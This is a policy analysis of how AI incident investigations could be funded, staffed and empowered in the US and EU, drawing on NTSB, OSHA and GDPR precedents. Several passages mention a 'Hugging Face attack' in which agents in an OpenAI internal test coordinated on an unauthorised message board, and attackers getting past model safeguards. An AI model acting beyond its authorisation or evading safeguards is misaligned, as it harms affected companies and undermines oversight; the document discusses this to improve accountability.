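CAISI's budget is small. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to a letter from members of the House, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP, a think tank, estimates that a share of a separate loan brings the total to about $15 million. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 42 specialists and leave almost nothing for computers.

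The president's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the budget to $27 million. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for a limited version of the centre, which could run basic evaluations but couldn't work AI incident response into industry standards. Doing everything the administration has asked of it would cost at least $84 million. None of these figures includes a standing team of incident investigators.

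CAISI can bring in outside help, but that takes time. In October, Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, published 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The partners had announced their agreement 20 months earlier. An investigator therefore needs to sign such contracts before an incident. Testing how much a model can help someone with dangerous chemistry also takes different skills from working out why a model did something nobody asked for.

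The centre's independence is in more doubt than its competence. In April 2026 it lost a new director within days of the appointment, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of its parent institute now also runs the centre. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

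Being closer to the president would be a bad arrangement for the centre when it investigated an incident in which the White House had a stake, such as one involving a model that the White House had encouraged a company to release. It may, as some people think, bring the centre more money, which would help with testing.

CAISI's freedom to publish is also uncertain. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The centre did ask for public comments in November on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps its users. But general guidance is less likely to embarrass anyone than a finding about a named company's model. Other developers can't learn from an investigation if its findings stay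 secret.

### State offices and Utah's investigation framework

Covino and colleagues want federal and state agencies to get better at receiving incident reports securely, checking them and assessing what they mean. Checking a report requires someone who can read the logs behind it. New York's oversight office, which also has to assess developers, has more reason to hire such a person than California's disaster agency does.

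Utah has an investigation plan but no frontier investigator. Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, wrote a framework for the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the academy published in March 2026. As StateScoop describes it, the process would work roughly as follows:

1. An AI system causes direct harm through its development, its use or what it produces.
2. The state brings together officials, developers and industry experts.
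3. This team looks for the root causes and for ways to prevent a repeat, leaving punishment aside.
4. The findings become public, because the company has already signed a pledge to share them.

The pledge is the cleverest part because it commits a company to publish before its lawyers have a particular incident to worry about. The company signs it when joining the state's "sandbox", a programme that relaxes some rules while the company tests an AI product.

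The framework starts with direct harm, so it could overlook near misses. It also puts developers on the investigating team, which makes sense because they can explain the system, but is risky if they help write the conclusion.

Utah doesn't appear to have adopted the framework. In December 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its website that it audits companies while their sandbox agreements are active, but didn't mention the framework. The office could introduce much of it without a new law, because the agreements already include negotiated safeguards and reporting requirements, according to ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*.

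Even then, it would reach few frontier developers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* explains that companies join the sandbox by choice and negotiate their terms. A large developer that doesn't need relief from a Utah rule has no reason to join. A health company might join with a product built on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model, and the office could then investigate the product. But if the cause lay in the model's training, the health company wouldn't have the records either.

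The office is also small and has another job. Under the Utah Code, the programme that includes the sandbox exists to study AI's risks and benefits and so inform state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Meet the Staff* lists nine people, including a consultant and a legal intern. The director and one of the two heads of research are mathematical modellers, which is a better start than most state offices could make. Most of the others work on policy, law or outreach.

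### How many investigators it would take

The NTSB gives an idea of the scale of a mature investigator. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it asks for $145 million to operate with 445 full-time staff, excluding the one-off cost of moving its headquarters. It expects more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 foreign ones. The request is more than 14 times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026.

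An AI incident investigator could be far smaller because it would have far fewer cases. Suppose developers file 40 incident reports a year and one in ten deserves a full investigation. If each of those four investigations takes six people four months, they would need 4 × 6 × 4 = 96 person-months, or eight full-time staff. Reviewing the other 36 reports, at two weeks of one person's time each, would add about one and a half posts.

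Cases won't arrive one after another, so eight people won't be enough. A body that wants to start work on the day of an incident needs a complete team on standby. If five certified bodies each keep a team of six, the country needs 30 investigators, and each team would spend a little over three months a year on full investigations.

The table compares this with a single shared pool. It assumes that the four cases arrive at random times and, for the separate bodies, that each body is equally likely to get any case. The last column gives the chance that, at any moment, some case has no team available.

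| Arrangement | Investigators | Yearly cost at $350,000 each | Chance that a case has no team |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pool with two teams | 12 | $4.2 million | 15% |
| One pool with three teams | 18 | $6.3 million | 5% |
| Five separate bodies with one team each | 30 | $10.5 million | 14% |

A pool of 12 people would provide about the same cover as 30 in separate offices, because an idle team in one state can't help a busy one in another. The separate teams would also cost slightly more than CAISI's appropriation, not counting computers.

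Whether separate bodies make sense depends heavily on how many reports deserve a full investigation. If one in four did, there would be ten cases a year, enough work for 20 people, and each of the five separate teams would be busy for about two-thirds of the year. Separate bodies would then look much more sensible. A regulator should therefore count serious cases for a year or two before it certifies many bodies.

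AI could also reduce the work. Agents can already read logs and write test code much faster than people, so four months may prove too long. But investigators might have trouble using the best agents. Covino and colleagues report that safeguards on commercial frontier models hindered Hugging Face's staff as they defended their systems. An investigator would need an agreement with a developer for less restricted access. It also shouldn't rely on the model under investigation, or another from the same company, to interpret the evidence. People would still have to interview engineers and defend the finding in public.

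### Sharing laboratories and people

A shared laboratory would save the most money. Certified AI bodies could keep their own investigators and use one national laboratory for isolated computers, evidence storage and reruns. The NTSB separates its investigators from its engineers in a similar way. Its four offices for aviation, roads, shipping, and railways and pipelines have about 240 staff in total, and a separate research and engineering office has 48.

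The laboratory doesn't have to be large. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new market of private assessors. The same reasoning applies to investigations.

Whoever runs the laboratory would have great influence over every finding. A regulator running it would have a conflict of interest if it had approved the failed model, so the certified body should be able to specify the tests and take the raw results to another laboratory. A private laboratory would avoid that conflict but might have AI developers as customers.

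Borrowing federal experts would be quicker to arrange. IFP suggests strengthening CAISI with staff loans and details from other agencies, and federal law also lets agencies lend employees to states. An expert on model training could join a state team for a month and leave its members better prepared for the next case. But IFP calls these measures piecemeal, and CAISI has few people to spare. A state would ask for them during a serious incident, when CAISI would need them itself.

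Help from abroad may be scarce too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Multistate teams look like the best way to staff investigations. If five certified bodies each employed four investigators, they would have 20 people, enough for three full teams and two people to read incoming reports. At IFP's rate, this would cost $7 million a year, a third less than five separate teams. Each state would still have its own staff, who would know its courts and companies.

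Such teams can fail for administrative reasons. A state legislature may object to paying an investigator who spends most of the year on another state's cases, and the four people at home may put local work first. The states would need a written agreement on who pays, who commands the team and who may read the evidence. Team members should also practise together at least once a year, because six people who have never met and use incompatible software would get little done on the first day of an incident. The NRC's programme is somewhat encouraging, since states already lend their specialists to review one another's work.

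## Legal powers to obtain evidence and enforce findings

Even a well-trained team with a good laboratory depends on the developer's records, and the developer may refuse to hand them over. State law can give a certified body most of the powers it needs against a company based in the same state. If the company is based elsewhere, the body would often need help from Congress.

### What the NTSB can demand

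The NTSB has much stronger powers to obtain evidence than current AI laws give any office, and many of those powers would suit an AI investigator.

The duty to preserve evidence has to come first. Under section 1134 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, everyone must preserve an aircraft involved in an accident and may move it only as the National Transportation Safety Board's regulations allow. The duty applies without an investigator's order. An AI law could likewise require a developer to stop deleting records as soon as it learns of a critical safety incident. The duty should be broad, because investigators can't predict where the evidence will be. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board that nobody had authorised. A rule that covered only the official test logs could have missed those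 messages.

Under section 1113 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the United States. If someone disobeys, the board can ask a federal court where that person lives, is found or does business to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. But a large developer can afford to contest a subpoena for months. An AI law should add a daily fine for delay, which a court could cancel if the developer had a good reason to object.

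NTSB staff can enter an accident site after showing their credentials and a written notice, and can inspect related records at reasonable hours. An AI incident may have happened in a cloud company's data centre, so the power of entry must extend beyond the developer's own buildings. Investigators may also need a warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that OSHA inspectors generally need a warrant if an employer turns them away, although they can get one without evidence of a crime.

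The best precedent for access to a model is a power the NTSB gained in May 2024. It can require manufacturers, operators and their suppliers to provide recorded data, the information needed to read it, and design data for the board's own simulations. Congress evidently thought that investigators shouldn't have to rely on a manufacturer's simulations. For AI, the equivalent evidence would be the logs, an explanation of their format, and the preserved model with its surrounding software. Investigators would usually test the model in a sealed room at the developer's premises to limit the risk of theft.

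The board also has sole authority to decide who carries out a test, what kind of test to run and who may watch. A certified body would need the same authority over tests in that sealed room, or the developer could insist on running them itself.

Interviews are harder to compel than company records. An investigator can summon an engineer, but an engineer who fears prosecution can refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment. The company can't use that right to withhold its records.

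### When the developer is in another state

Alabama's attorney general could send OpenAI a subpoena in August 2026, but if a company refuses to comply, only a court with authority over that company can enforce the subpoena. A state court usually has that authority if the case arises from the company's business or conduct in the state. New York courts could plausibly claim authority over a case about the attack on Hugging Face, which has an office there. A state whose only connection was that its residents used ChatGPT would have a weaker claim to authority over a case about an internal test in California. That state would also normally need a California court's help to question an engineer in San Francisco.

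States could try two ways to enforce investigative demands against out-of-state developers. They could require developers that sell to their residents to accept these demands as a condition of doing business, though developers might challenge such a law in court. They could also agree to enforce one another's subpoenas, but that would work only among states that joined. The joint lead proposed earlier, in which the developer's home state works with another state, avoids much of the problem because the home state's courts can enforce the demands.

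Congress could solve the problem more completely by letting certified bodies enforce their demands for evidence in federal court, as the NTSB can. The table shows roughly how the powers divide.

| Power | What state law could provide | What would need a federal statute |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving evidence | A duty on developers that do business in the state | The same duty nationwide, including for cloud companies |
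| Subpoenas for records | Demands enforceable against companies with enough connection to the state | Enforcement in federal court wherever the company is |
| Entry and inspection | Entry to premises in the state | Entry to premises in other states |
| Interviews | Summonses to people in the state | Summonses across state lines, and protection for transcripts in every court |
| Access to the model | Tests at premises in the state | Tests elsewhere, and a clear exception to federal preemption |
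| Penalties for refusal | State fines and contempt of state courts | Federal fines and contempt of federal courts |
| Corrective orders | Orders about business in the state | Orders to every developer in the country |

The federal Stored Communications Act limits when some online services can give the government the contents of users' messages, often requiring a warrant. How it applies to conversations with an AI model isn't settled. The logs of an internal test may contain no customer messages, but an investigator examining a released model could face this question within the first week, so a federal AI law should address it.

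### What the FTC's demands reach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can already demand extensive evidence from AI companies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on October 14, 2026. The subpoenas asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. They were part of an investigation that began in the summer, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

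On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC could do all this without a new AI law because it can investigate unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer told customers that its models were secure when it knew otherwise, the FTC would have an obvious case. The case would be less obvious if an internal test harmed another company, though the FTC could argue that the developer's safeguards were unfair to consumers.

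Even where the FTC's power is clear, it gathers evidence for a possible lawsuit, so an investigation could end in a complaint or settlement without explaining why a model misbehaved. A certified body might not be able to use the documents either. The FTC can share them with state law-enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential and use them for law enforcement, but an office that only looks for causes wouldn't obviously qualify.

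The investigation is also unlikely to encourage company staff to speak openly. The FTC's chairman co-chairs the White House task force that ordered developers to report incidents immediately. Anthropic has warned investors that it expects to keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and the demand for its executives' testimony came on the day it was presenting its planned share sale to them. The timing doesn't prove that the FTC had a political motive, but a lawyer would still advise those executives to speak cautiously.

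### How the NTSB protects candour

National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigations have no opposing parties and don't determine blame or liability, according to FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*. Under section 1154 of the U.S. Code, nobody can use any part of an NTSB accident report in a lawsuit for damages over matters in the report. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, has a similar rule. eCFR's *Scope of permissible testimony* explains that letting Chemical Safety Board staff testify as experts would undermine the rule, because they might repeat the report's opinions in court.

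The law only partly protects NTSB reports from use in legal proceedings. In damages suits, courts can't use the report that gives the probable cause, but they can admit the investigators' factual reports, according to eCFR's *Definitions*. A jury could therefore hear a witness's statement if it appears in a factual report. The statutory ban also mentions only damages, so it doesn't by itself stop a regulator from seeking a fine or a prosecutor from bringing charges.

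Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. The board can't release them publicly, although it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. A judge can give a party to a lawsuit a recording only after reviewing it privately and deciding that the party couldn't get a fair trial without it. The judge must then limit its use to that case. The same rule would suit interviews with AI engineers, because it would protect the engineers without making it impossible for an injured person to prove a case.

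The NTSB also lets companies help with the technical work. Under a form that the NTSB asks participants to sign, a company must follow the board's directions and must not withhold relevant information, and it can lose its place if it harms the investigation. An AI developer would probably want to keep its place because its engineers would learn early what had gone wrong.

### Regulators that investigate and punish

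OSHA investigates workplace deaths, and it can fine employers for violations and order them to correct hazards without asking another agency. Employers therefore have a strong reason to take its inspectors seriously, but a manager who may have caused a violation has good reason to say little. OSHA generally has only six months from a violation to issue a citation, which encourages inspectors to concentrate on what they can prove quickly. A difficult AI investigation could take longer than six months.

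The case for separating investigation from punishment rests largely on aviation and on research into incident reporting, such as Wei and Heim's. It is weaker when investigators can establish what happened and why from records alone, because they then rely less on candid testimony. Investigators can learn much of what the agents did in the Hugging Face attack from the logs, but they are less likely to learn from them why OpenAI kept testing after it had detected irregular activity in May. For that, they would need candid answers from the people who made the decision.

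### A split between two offices

A state could separate investigation from enforcement without creating a second new agency. Its certified body would look for causes, and its attorney general would continue to enforce the law.

Suppose California had done this in July 2026, and an OpenAI engineer told the certified body that they had ignored a warning because of a deadline. The body could publish the ignored warning as a cause without naming the engineer. The attorney general couldn't obtain the interview transcript but could still subpoena the warning and any messages about the deadline. Giving a document to the certified body must not protect the original from subpoena, or a company could quickly hand over its damaging documents and then refuse to give them to anyone else.

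The protection would need exceptions for witnesses who lie or destroy evidence, and for information about an immediate danger. The certified body should explain these exceptions before each interview, because an engineer who learns of them afterwards will warn others.

The split is less reassuring once lawsuits begin. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, and a nonprofit group had already sued it. Even if nobody can quote an interview in court, the other side may learn from an engineer's answers which documents to ask for, so company lawyers might tell everyone to say as little as possible. The certified body should hold its most important interviews in the first few weeks. A law could make the attorney general wait, say, 60 days before questioning the same people, while still allowing orders to preserve evidence. Attorneys general may dislike this, and they should be able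 to ask a judge to end the wait if people are in danger.

California's confidentiality law wouldn't bind Alabama's courts, and federal courts generally apply federal rules on privileged evidence in cases under federal law. Only Congress could guarantee witnesses the same protection in every state and federal court. If it doesn't, states should tell them how limited their protection is.

### Recommendations or orders

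An investigator that can't punish anyone still needs a way to get its findings acted on. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but under section 1135 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. The Secretary can refuse but must give detailed reasons, and the board publishes both the recommendation and the answer. The board can also send its recommendations to Congress without another agency's approval, which would be valuable for a body like CAISI, whose freedom to publish is in doubt.

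Certified AI bodies should be able to send recommendations to developers on the same terms, perhaps giving them 30 days to answer. A company that publicly refused to fix a fault and then suffered the same failure would have trouble defending itself in court, though a developer racing its competitors might refuse anyway.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is an evidence-backed argument that the model doesn't pose unacceptable risks, such as major cyberattacks. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm. The developer would have to tell a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it. The agency would coordinate any emergency containment.

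The agency would then have two powers. An "intelligence-gathering" authority would let it obtain documents, test results and extensive access to the model, including some of its internal workings. A "security-strengthening" authority would let it require changes from every relevant developer, not only the one involved. Ortega calls these changes recommendations, but companies would have to carry them out.

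In Ortega's example, someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. The developer notifies the agency six hours after discovering the misuse, and the agency helps protect the grid. Twenty days after the report, investigators use the full logs and repeated tests to work out how the attacker got past the model's safeguards. The agency then has developers test their models against similar attacks before release.

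The definition of an incident is clever because it catches near misses and makes developers do much of the thinking in advance. But Ortega acknowledges that it also gives them a reason to claim as little as possible in their documents. One suggested remedy is for the same agency to review each document before release. The agency would then have a conflict of interest if a document it had accepted proved wrong, and the proposal has no separate investigator. The proposal also covers only models that are already public, although Ortega says the documents could in principle cover internal use. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so it might not have been covered.

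The power to obtain evidence and the power to enforce findings could belong to different bodies. A certified body could gather the evidence and propose a change, and the central regulator could decide whether to impose it on every developer. The regulator would be responsible for the cost its decision imposed on the industry, and investigators wouldn't have to negotiate with companies they might need to interview again.

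A corrective order should also state what evidence would be enough to lift it. Perez reviewed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping a system. None fully explained what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart. When the US government issued an order on two Anthropic models in June 2026, it gave no specific national-security finding, and full access returned only after Anthropic had trained a new filter against a known way around the safeguards. With a published test for lifting the order, the company would have known from the start what it had to fix.

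### Secrets, public records and whistleblowers

A developer shouldn't be able to block a finding by calling it a trade secret. The NTSB can disclose trade secrets to protect public health and safety. It must first give the owner a chance to comment, unless the delay would be harmful. AI investigators could follow the same rule when disclosing a faulty safeguard that other companies use. They should never publish model weights, and should withhold attack instructions until developers have fixed the weakness. The federal crime of leaking trade secrets covers federal employees, so states would need their own penalties. States would also need rules for investigators who leave to work for a competitor of a company they investigated, which is likely because so few people have the skills.

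When several governments hold the same file, a competitor or journalist could request it from whichever state had the weakest exemptions in its public-records law. A federal statute could set one rule for all copies, protecting raw evidence but requiring a public report by a deadline. California's blanket exemption for incident reports is too broad for a finished investigation, because other developers can't fix a fault they never hear about. By contrast, the public can request NTSB records unless an exception applies.

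No state law can entitle an investigator to read classified information. A developer with a defence contract might break federal law by showing certain logs to a state official, even under subpoena. Congress could set a deadline for granting security clearances to a few investigators in each certified body. It could also let an official from outside the contracting agency review whether the evidence needs to stay secret.

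Some of the most useful information may come from employees before any investigation starts. As enacted, California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain serious dangers to the state attorney general or federal authorities. A state that creates a certified body should also protect reports made to that body, and should cover contractors as well as employees. Congress would have to act to give an engineer in Texas the same protection. Whistleblowers should also be able to choose which office receives their complaint. Otherwise, someone who wants the company punished might find that the complaint has gone to a safety office that must keep it confidential.

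### What Congress can ask of a state

Congress can offer a state these powers but can't order the state to use them. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't make states enact or enforce a federal regulatory programme. *Printz v. United States* (1997) applied the same principle to state and local law enforcement officials, in a case about a statute that required local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers. Congress therefore couldn't order California's Office of Emergency Services to investigate a frontier AI incident, or make New York's police collect logs for a federal inquiry.

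Justia's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) summarises a ruling on a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting. The Court found no difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one. Congress can still preempt state law, but only by regulating private actors.

*Murphy* matters for the arguments over AI preemption. In July 2025, according to Hung, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, argued that such a ban could violate the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states powers the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend because it sets federal rules for developers as well as displacing some state rules.

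These rulings still leave Congress free to use grants and conditional preemption. The Congressional Research Service (2018) confirms that Congress can make a state's power to regulate an activity depend on following federal standards. An AI statute could therefore let only certified states run their own incident investigations under laws written for AI. That would put considerable pressure on states to apply, but it would also prevent a state that had been refused a certificate from checking a weak federal investigator. Grants would be the better choice, at least until the federal office had shown it could investigate incidents competently. The grant conditions would have to leave states a real choice. As Epstein Becker Green explains, the Court applied this limit to the Medicaid expansion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012).

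The ban on commandeering also affects how the central regulator can take back an investigation. A federal order telling state officials to hand over their files and keep working on the case could be unconstitutional under *Printz*. The state should agree to those duties when it applies for certification, in return for money and federal subpoena powers. It should also be free to leave the program after finishing or handing over its open cases. Congress would still need to fund a federal team, because it can't make any state apply.

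## National investigators under European and international bodies

The European Union, unlike Congress, can order its members to run regulatory offices. The EU's AI Act requires every member country to name an authority to handle certain AI incidents and leaves other incidents to the European Commission. But no country has to prove, before cases arrive, that its authority can investigate them.

### Systems and models

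The Act distinguishes AI systems from the general-purpose models inside them. A system counts as high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as sorting emergency patients or job applications, or acts as a safety component in some regulated products. Article 73, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority (a national product regulator) in the country where the incident happened.

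Under Article 88, the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Article 55 requires a company whose model is capable enough to pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the office without undue delay. These rules became enforceable on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

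| | High-risk system | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| Who receives the report | The authority of the country where the incident happened | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days at most, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code of Practice sets limits in days |
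| Who can order changes | Mainly the national authority | The Commission |
| Start | High-risk duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | Enforceable since August 2026 |

In September 2025, the European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 of the EU AI Act, and expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026 (*AI Act*, 2025). The EU then postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (*Regulating AI Agents*). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so national authorities will probably receive few reports under it before those dates.

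Some countries need the extra time. Article 70 gave them until August 2025 to name their authorities, and many missed the date. A year later Denmark still hadn't named a national supervisor and had no route for complaints, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). Article 70 also requires each authority to have enough staff with a deep understanding of AI, and hiring them would take much longer than naming an office.

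The Commission's own team is small too. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late September the AI Office had about 40 people working on safety, according to a New York Times figure cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Forty people would be plenty for a few investigations a year, but they also have to supervise every major model sold in Europe. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained after the summer's hacking incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

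### A death in a Dutch hospital

Suppose that in 2028 a Dutch hospital uses an AI system to decide which emergency patients to see first. A Dutch company built the system on a frontier model from California. The system ranks a patient having a heart attack as a minor case, and the patient dies in the waiting room.

The hospital tells the company about the death. The company must report to the Dutch authority as soon as it finds that the system caused or probably caused the death, and no later than ten days after learning of the death. It can send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, but until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause. This rule is sensible because fixing the fault could destroy the evidence.

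The Dutch authority must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has taken any action, under the last paragraph of *Article 73*.

The arrangement works reasonably well up to this point, but it gets harder if the Dutch investigators find that the company's software passed on the right information and the model misread it. They would then want the Californian developer's records. If the developer refuses and the investigators have tried every appropriate way to get the records, Article 75 lets them ask the AI Office to enforce access. The office has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant to whether the hospital system broke the rules, and that material may not be enough to explain the death. If the developer deletes logs after 30 days, that evening's records could be gone before the request reaches Brussels.

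The developer may owe the AI Office its own report. Under the Code of Practice, that report is due within ten days after the developer learns that its model was involved in a death, and it should include a root cause analysis, which California's SB 53 doesn't require. But the developer might not know that its model was involved unless the Dutch company tells it.

The inquiry could end with two accounts of the same death. The Dutch authority can order the hospital system off the market, but only the Commission can require changes to the model. The Act allows joint investigations coordinated by the AI Office, but it doesn't settle whose explanation prevails. If a patient in Germany dies the following week after an error by the same model, that report goes to a German authority, and only the Commission would be certain to hear of both deaths.

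If the Californian company had sold the hospital system itself, Article 75 would have let the AI Office supervise both the system and the model. The Commission's original proposal for the 2026 amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would have made this power exclusive for most such systems. That would avoid the split for a company's own products but not for the many products that other firms build on its models.

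The Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, also has an interest in some of these cases, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, in an analysis summarised by Uuk, wants the law's enforcers and the AI Office to connect their risk assessments. The Commission could otherwise open two files on the same ChatGPT incident.

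### A division by statute

The Act assigns the case in this example to the Dutch authority, which doesn't act on the Commission's behalf. The Netherlands chooses, staffs and pays for the authority. The Commission never certified it, so it has no certificate to withdraw. This arrangement divides the work by statute, unlike the US programmes, which delegate work to states they certify.

Each country must report every two years on its authorities' money and staff, and a board of national representatives can discuss the results and recommend improvements. If an authority is clearly unable to do its job, the Commission can take the country to the EU's Court of Justice for failing in its duties. That takes years and wouldn't fix an investigation already under way. The Commission can't simply send its own people to finish the Dutch case.

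The advantage of the EU system is that every country must have an authority, so a victim always has an office to turn to, whereas a US state can decline to join a federal programme. The EU could keep that requirement and also certify a few authorities for harder work. The AI Office might test authorities with staged incidents and give those that solve them direct access to model records. The Dutch investigators could then skip the 30-day wait, and a country without such a team could ask for their help.

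### Ireland and the home-country rule

European data protection offers more than eight years of evidence about one regulator deferring to another. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads cross-border cases. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a vote that binds the lead authority.

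Google, Meta, TikTok and many other companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads a large share of the biggest cases. Eight of the first nine disputes that the board settled this way concerned drafts from the Irish commission. The table lists three of them.

| Case | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine | Length of inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
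| Twitter, for reporting a data breach late | €135,000–€275,000 | €450,000 | About 23 months |
| WhatsApp, for not telling people how it used their data | €30–50 million | €225 million | About 33 months |
| Meta, for sending Europeans' data to the United States | None | €1.2 billion | About 33 months |

The Twitter case, the closest to an AI incident report, took almost two years to decide that the company had filed a notice late. Other cases took longer. The privacy group noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and Ireland announced its decisions in January 2023, after the board had rejected its reading of the law. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a persistent critic, calculated in 2023 that other authorities had overruled about three-quarters of Ireland's decisions in major EU cases.

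The Irish regulator argues that it has a workload no other authority faces, that fair procedure takes time, and that a rushed decision would be overturned in court. By its own count, it imposed two-thirds of the fines issued across Europe in 2022. This is a reasonable defence, though some of those fines were large partly because the board had insisted on it. The disputes are also unrepresentative, because the authorities settle most cross-border cases without a vote.

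The European Data Protection Board can correct a low fine more easily than a gap in the evidence. It works from the lead authority's file, so it can raise a fine in a few weeks but can't consider evidence that was never collected. In December 2022 it told Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate further how Meta used sensitive data. The regulator went to court, arguing that the board had no power to direct its investigations. The EU's General Court ruled for the board in January 2025, more than two years after the instruction. In an AI case, the developer might have replaced the model several times by then.

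A new regulation on GDPR procedure, which applies from April 2027, limits most cross-border investigations to 15 months and allows 12 more for the most complex ones. It also requires the lead authority to share a summary of the key issues early, so that the other authorities can object to the scope of a case before the investigation is finished. The early summary is the more useful idea for AI. A certified body leading an investigation could circulate a list of suspected causes and requested evidence within the first two weeks, so that other bodies could point out missing logs before they are deleted.

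OpenAI's move to establish itself in Ireland changed which national authority would investigate it next, though the move was legal and may have had nothing to do with regulators. In March 2023, before the move, Italy's data-protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT's use of Italians' data. It could do this because OpenAI had no European base and therefore no lead authority. After the move, the Italian authority finished its case on the earlier conduct but sent its file to the Irish authority in case any breaches were continuing.

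Under the AI Act, developers of frontier models can't choose a lenient country because the Commission handles every case, though this could create a backlog there. A home-country rule might still suit smaller incidents if other authorities could join the investigation from the start, similar to the paired state teams proposed earlier for the United States.

### An organisation that certifies countries

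Outside the EU, no institution has the Commission's powers over national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes creating one, an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. The IAIO would set minimum standards for regulating AI outside military and intelligence work, then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them.

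In the version they outline, a certified country would have to license frontier models above a computing threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centres. The example threshold for models is 10^24 operations, one hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. National regulators would oversee the companies, and the IAIO would examine the regulators. The IAIO could also monitor companies directly for any country that asked, so small countries would not have to pay for their own expert agency.

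The organisation would have no power to punish anyone. Instead, participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs needed to build AI. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, which is clever because the bans would then apply by default. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes a new political decision, which each government would rather leave to the others. With the bans already in national law, governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

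They admit that if one large market left, others might follow, and the stronger version of the agreement could fail. They also acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, because a customs officer can inspect a shipment of chips but can't tell which model wrote the code in a washing machine.

The evidence that such systems work is mixed. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which evaluates countries' anti-money-laundering rules. They report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The increase mostly reflects new laws, however, and FATF itself found that many countries still struggled to use them effectively, a weakness that pipeline certification shares.

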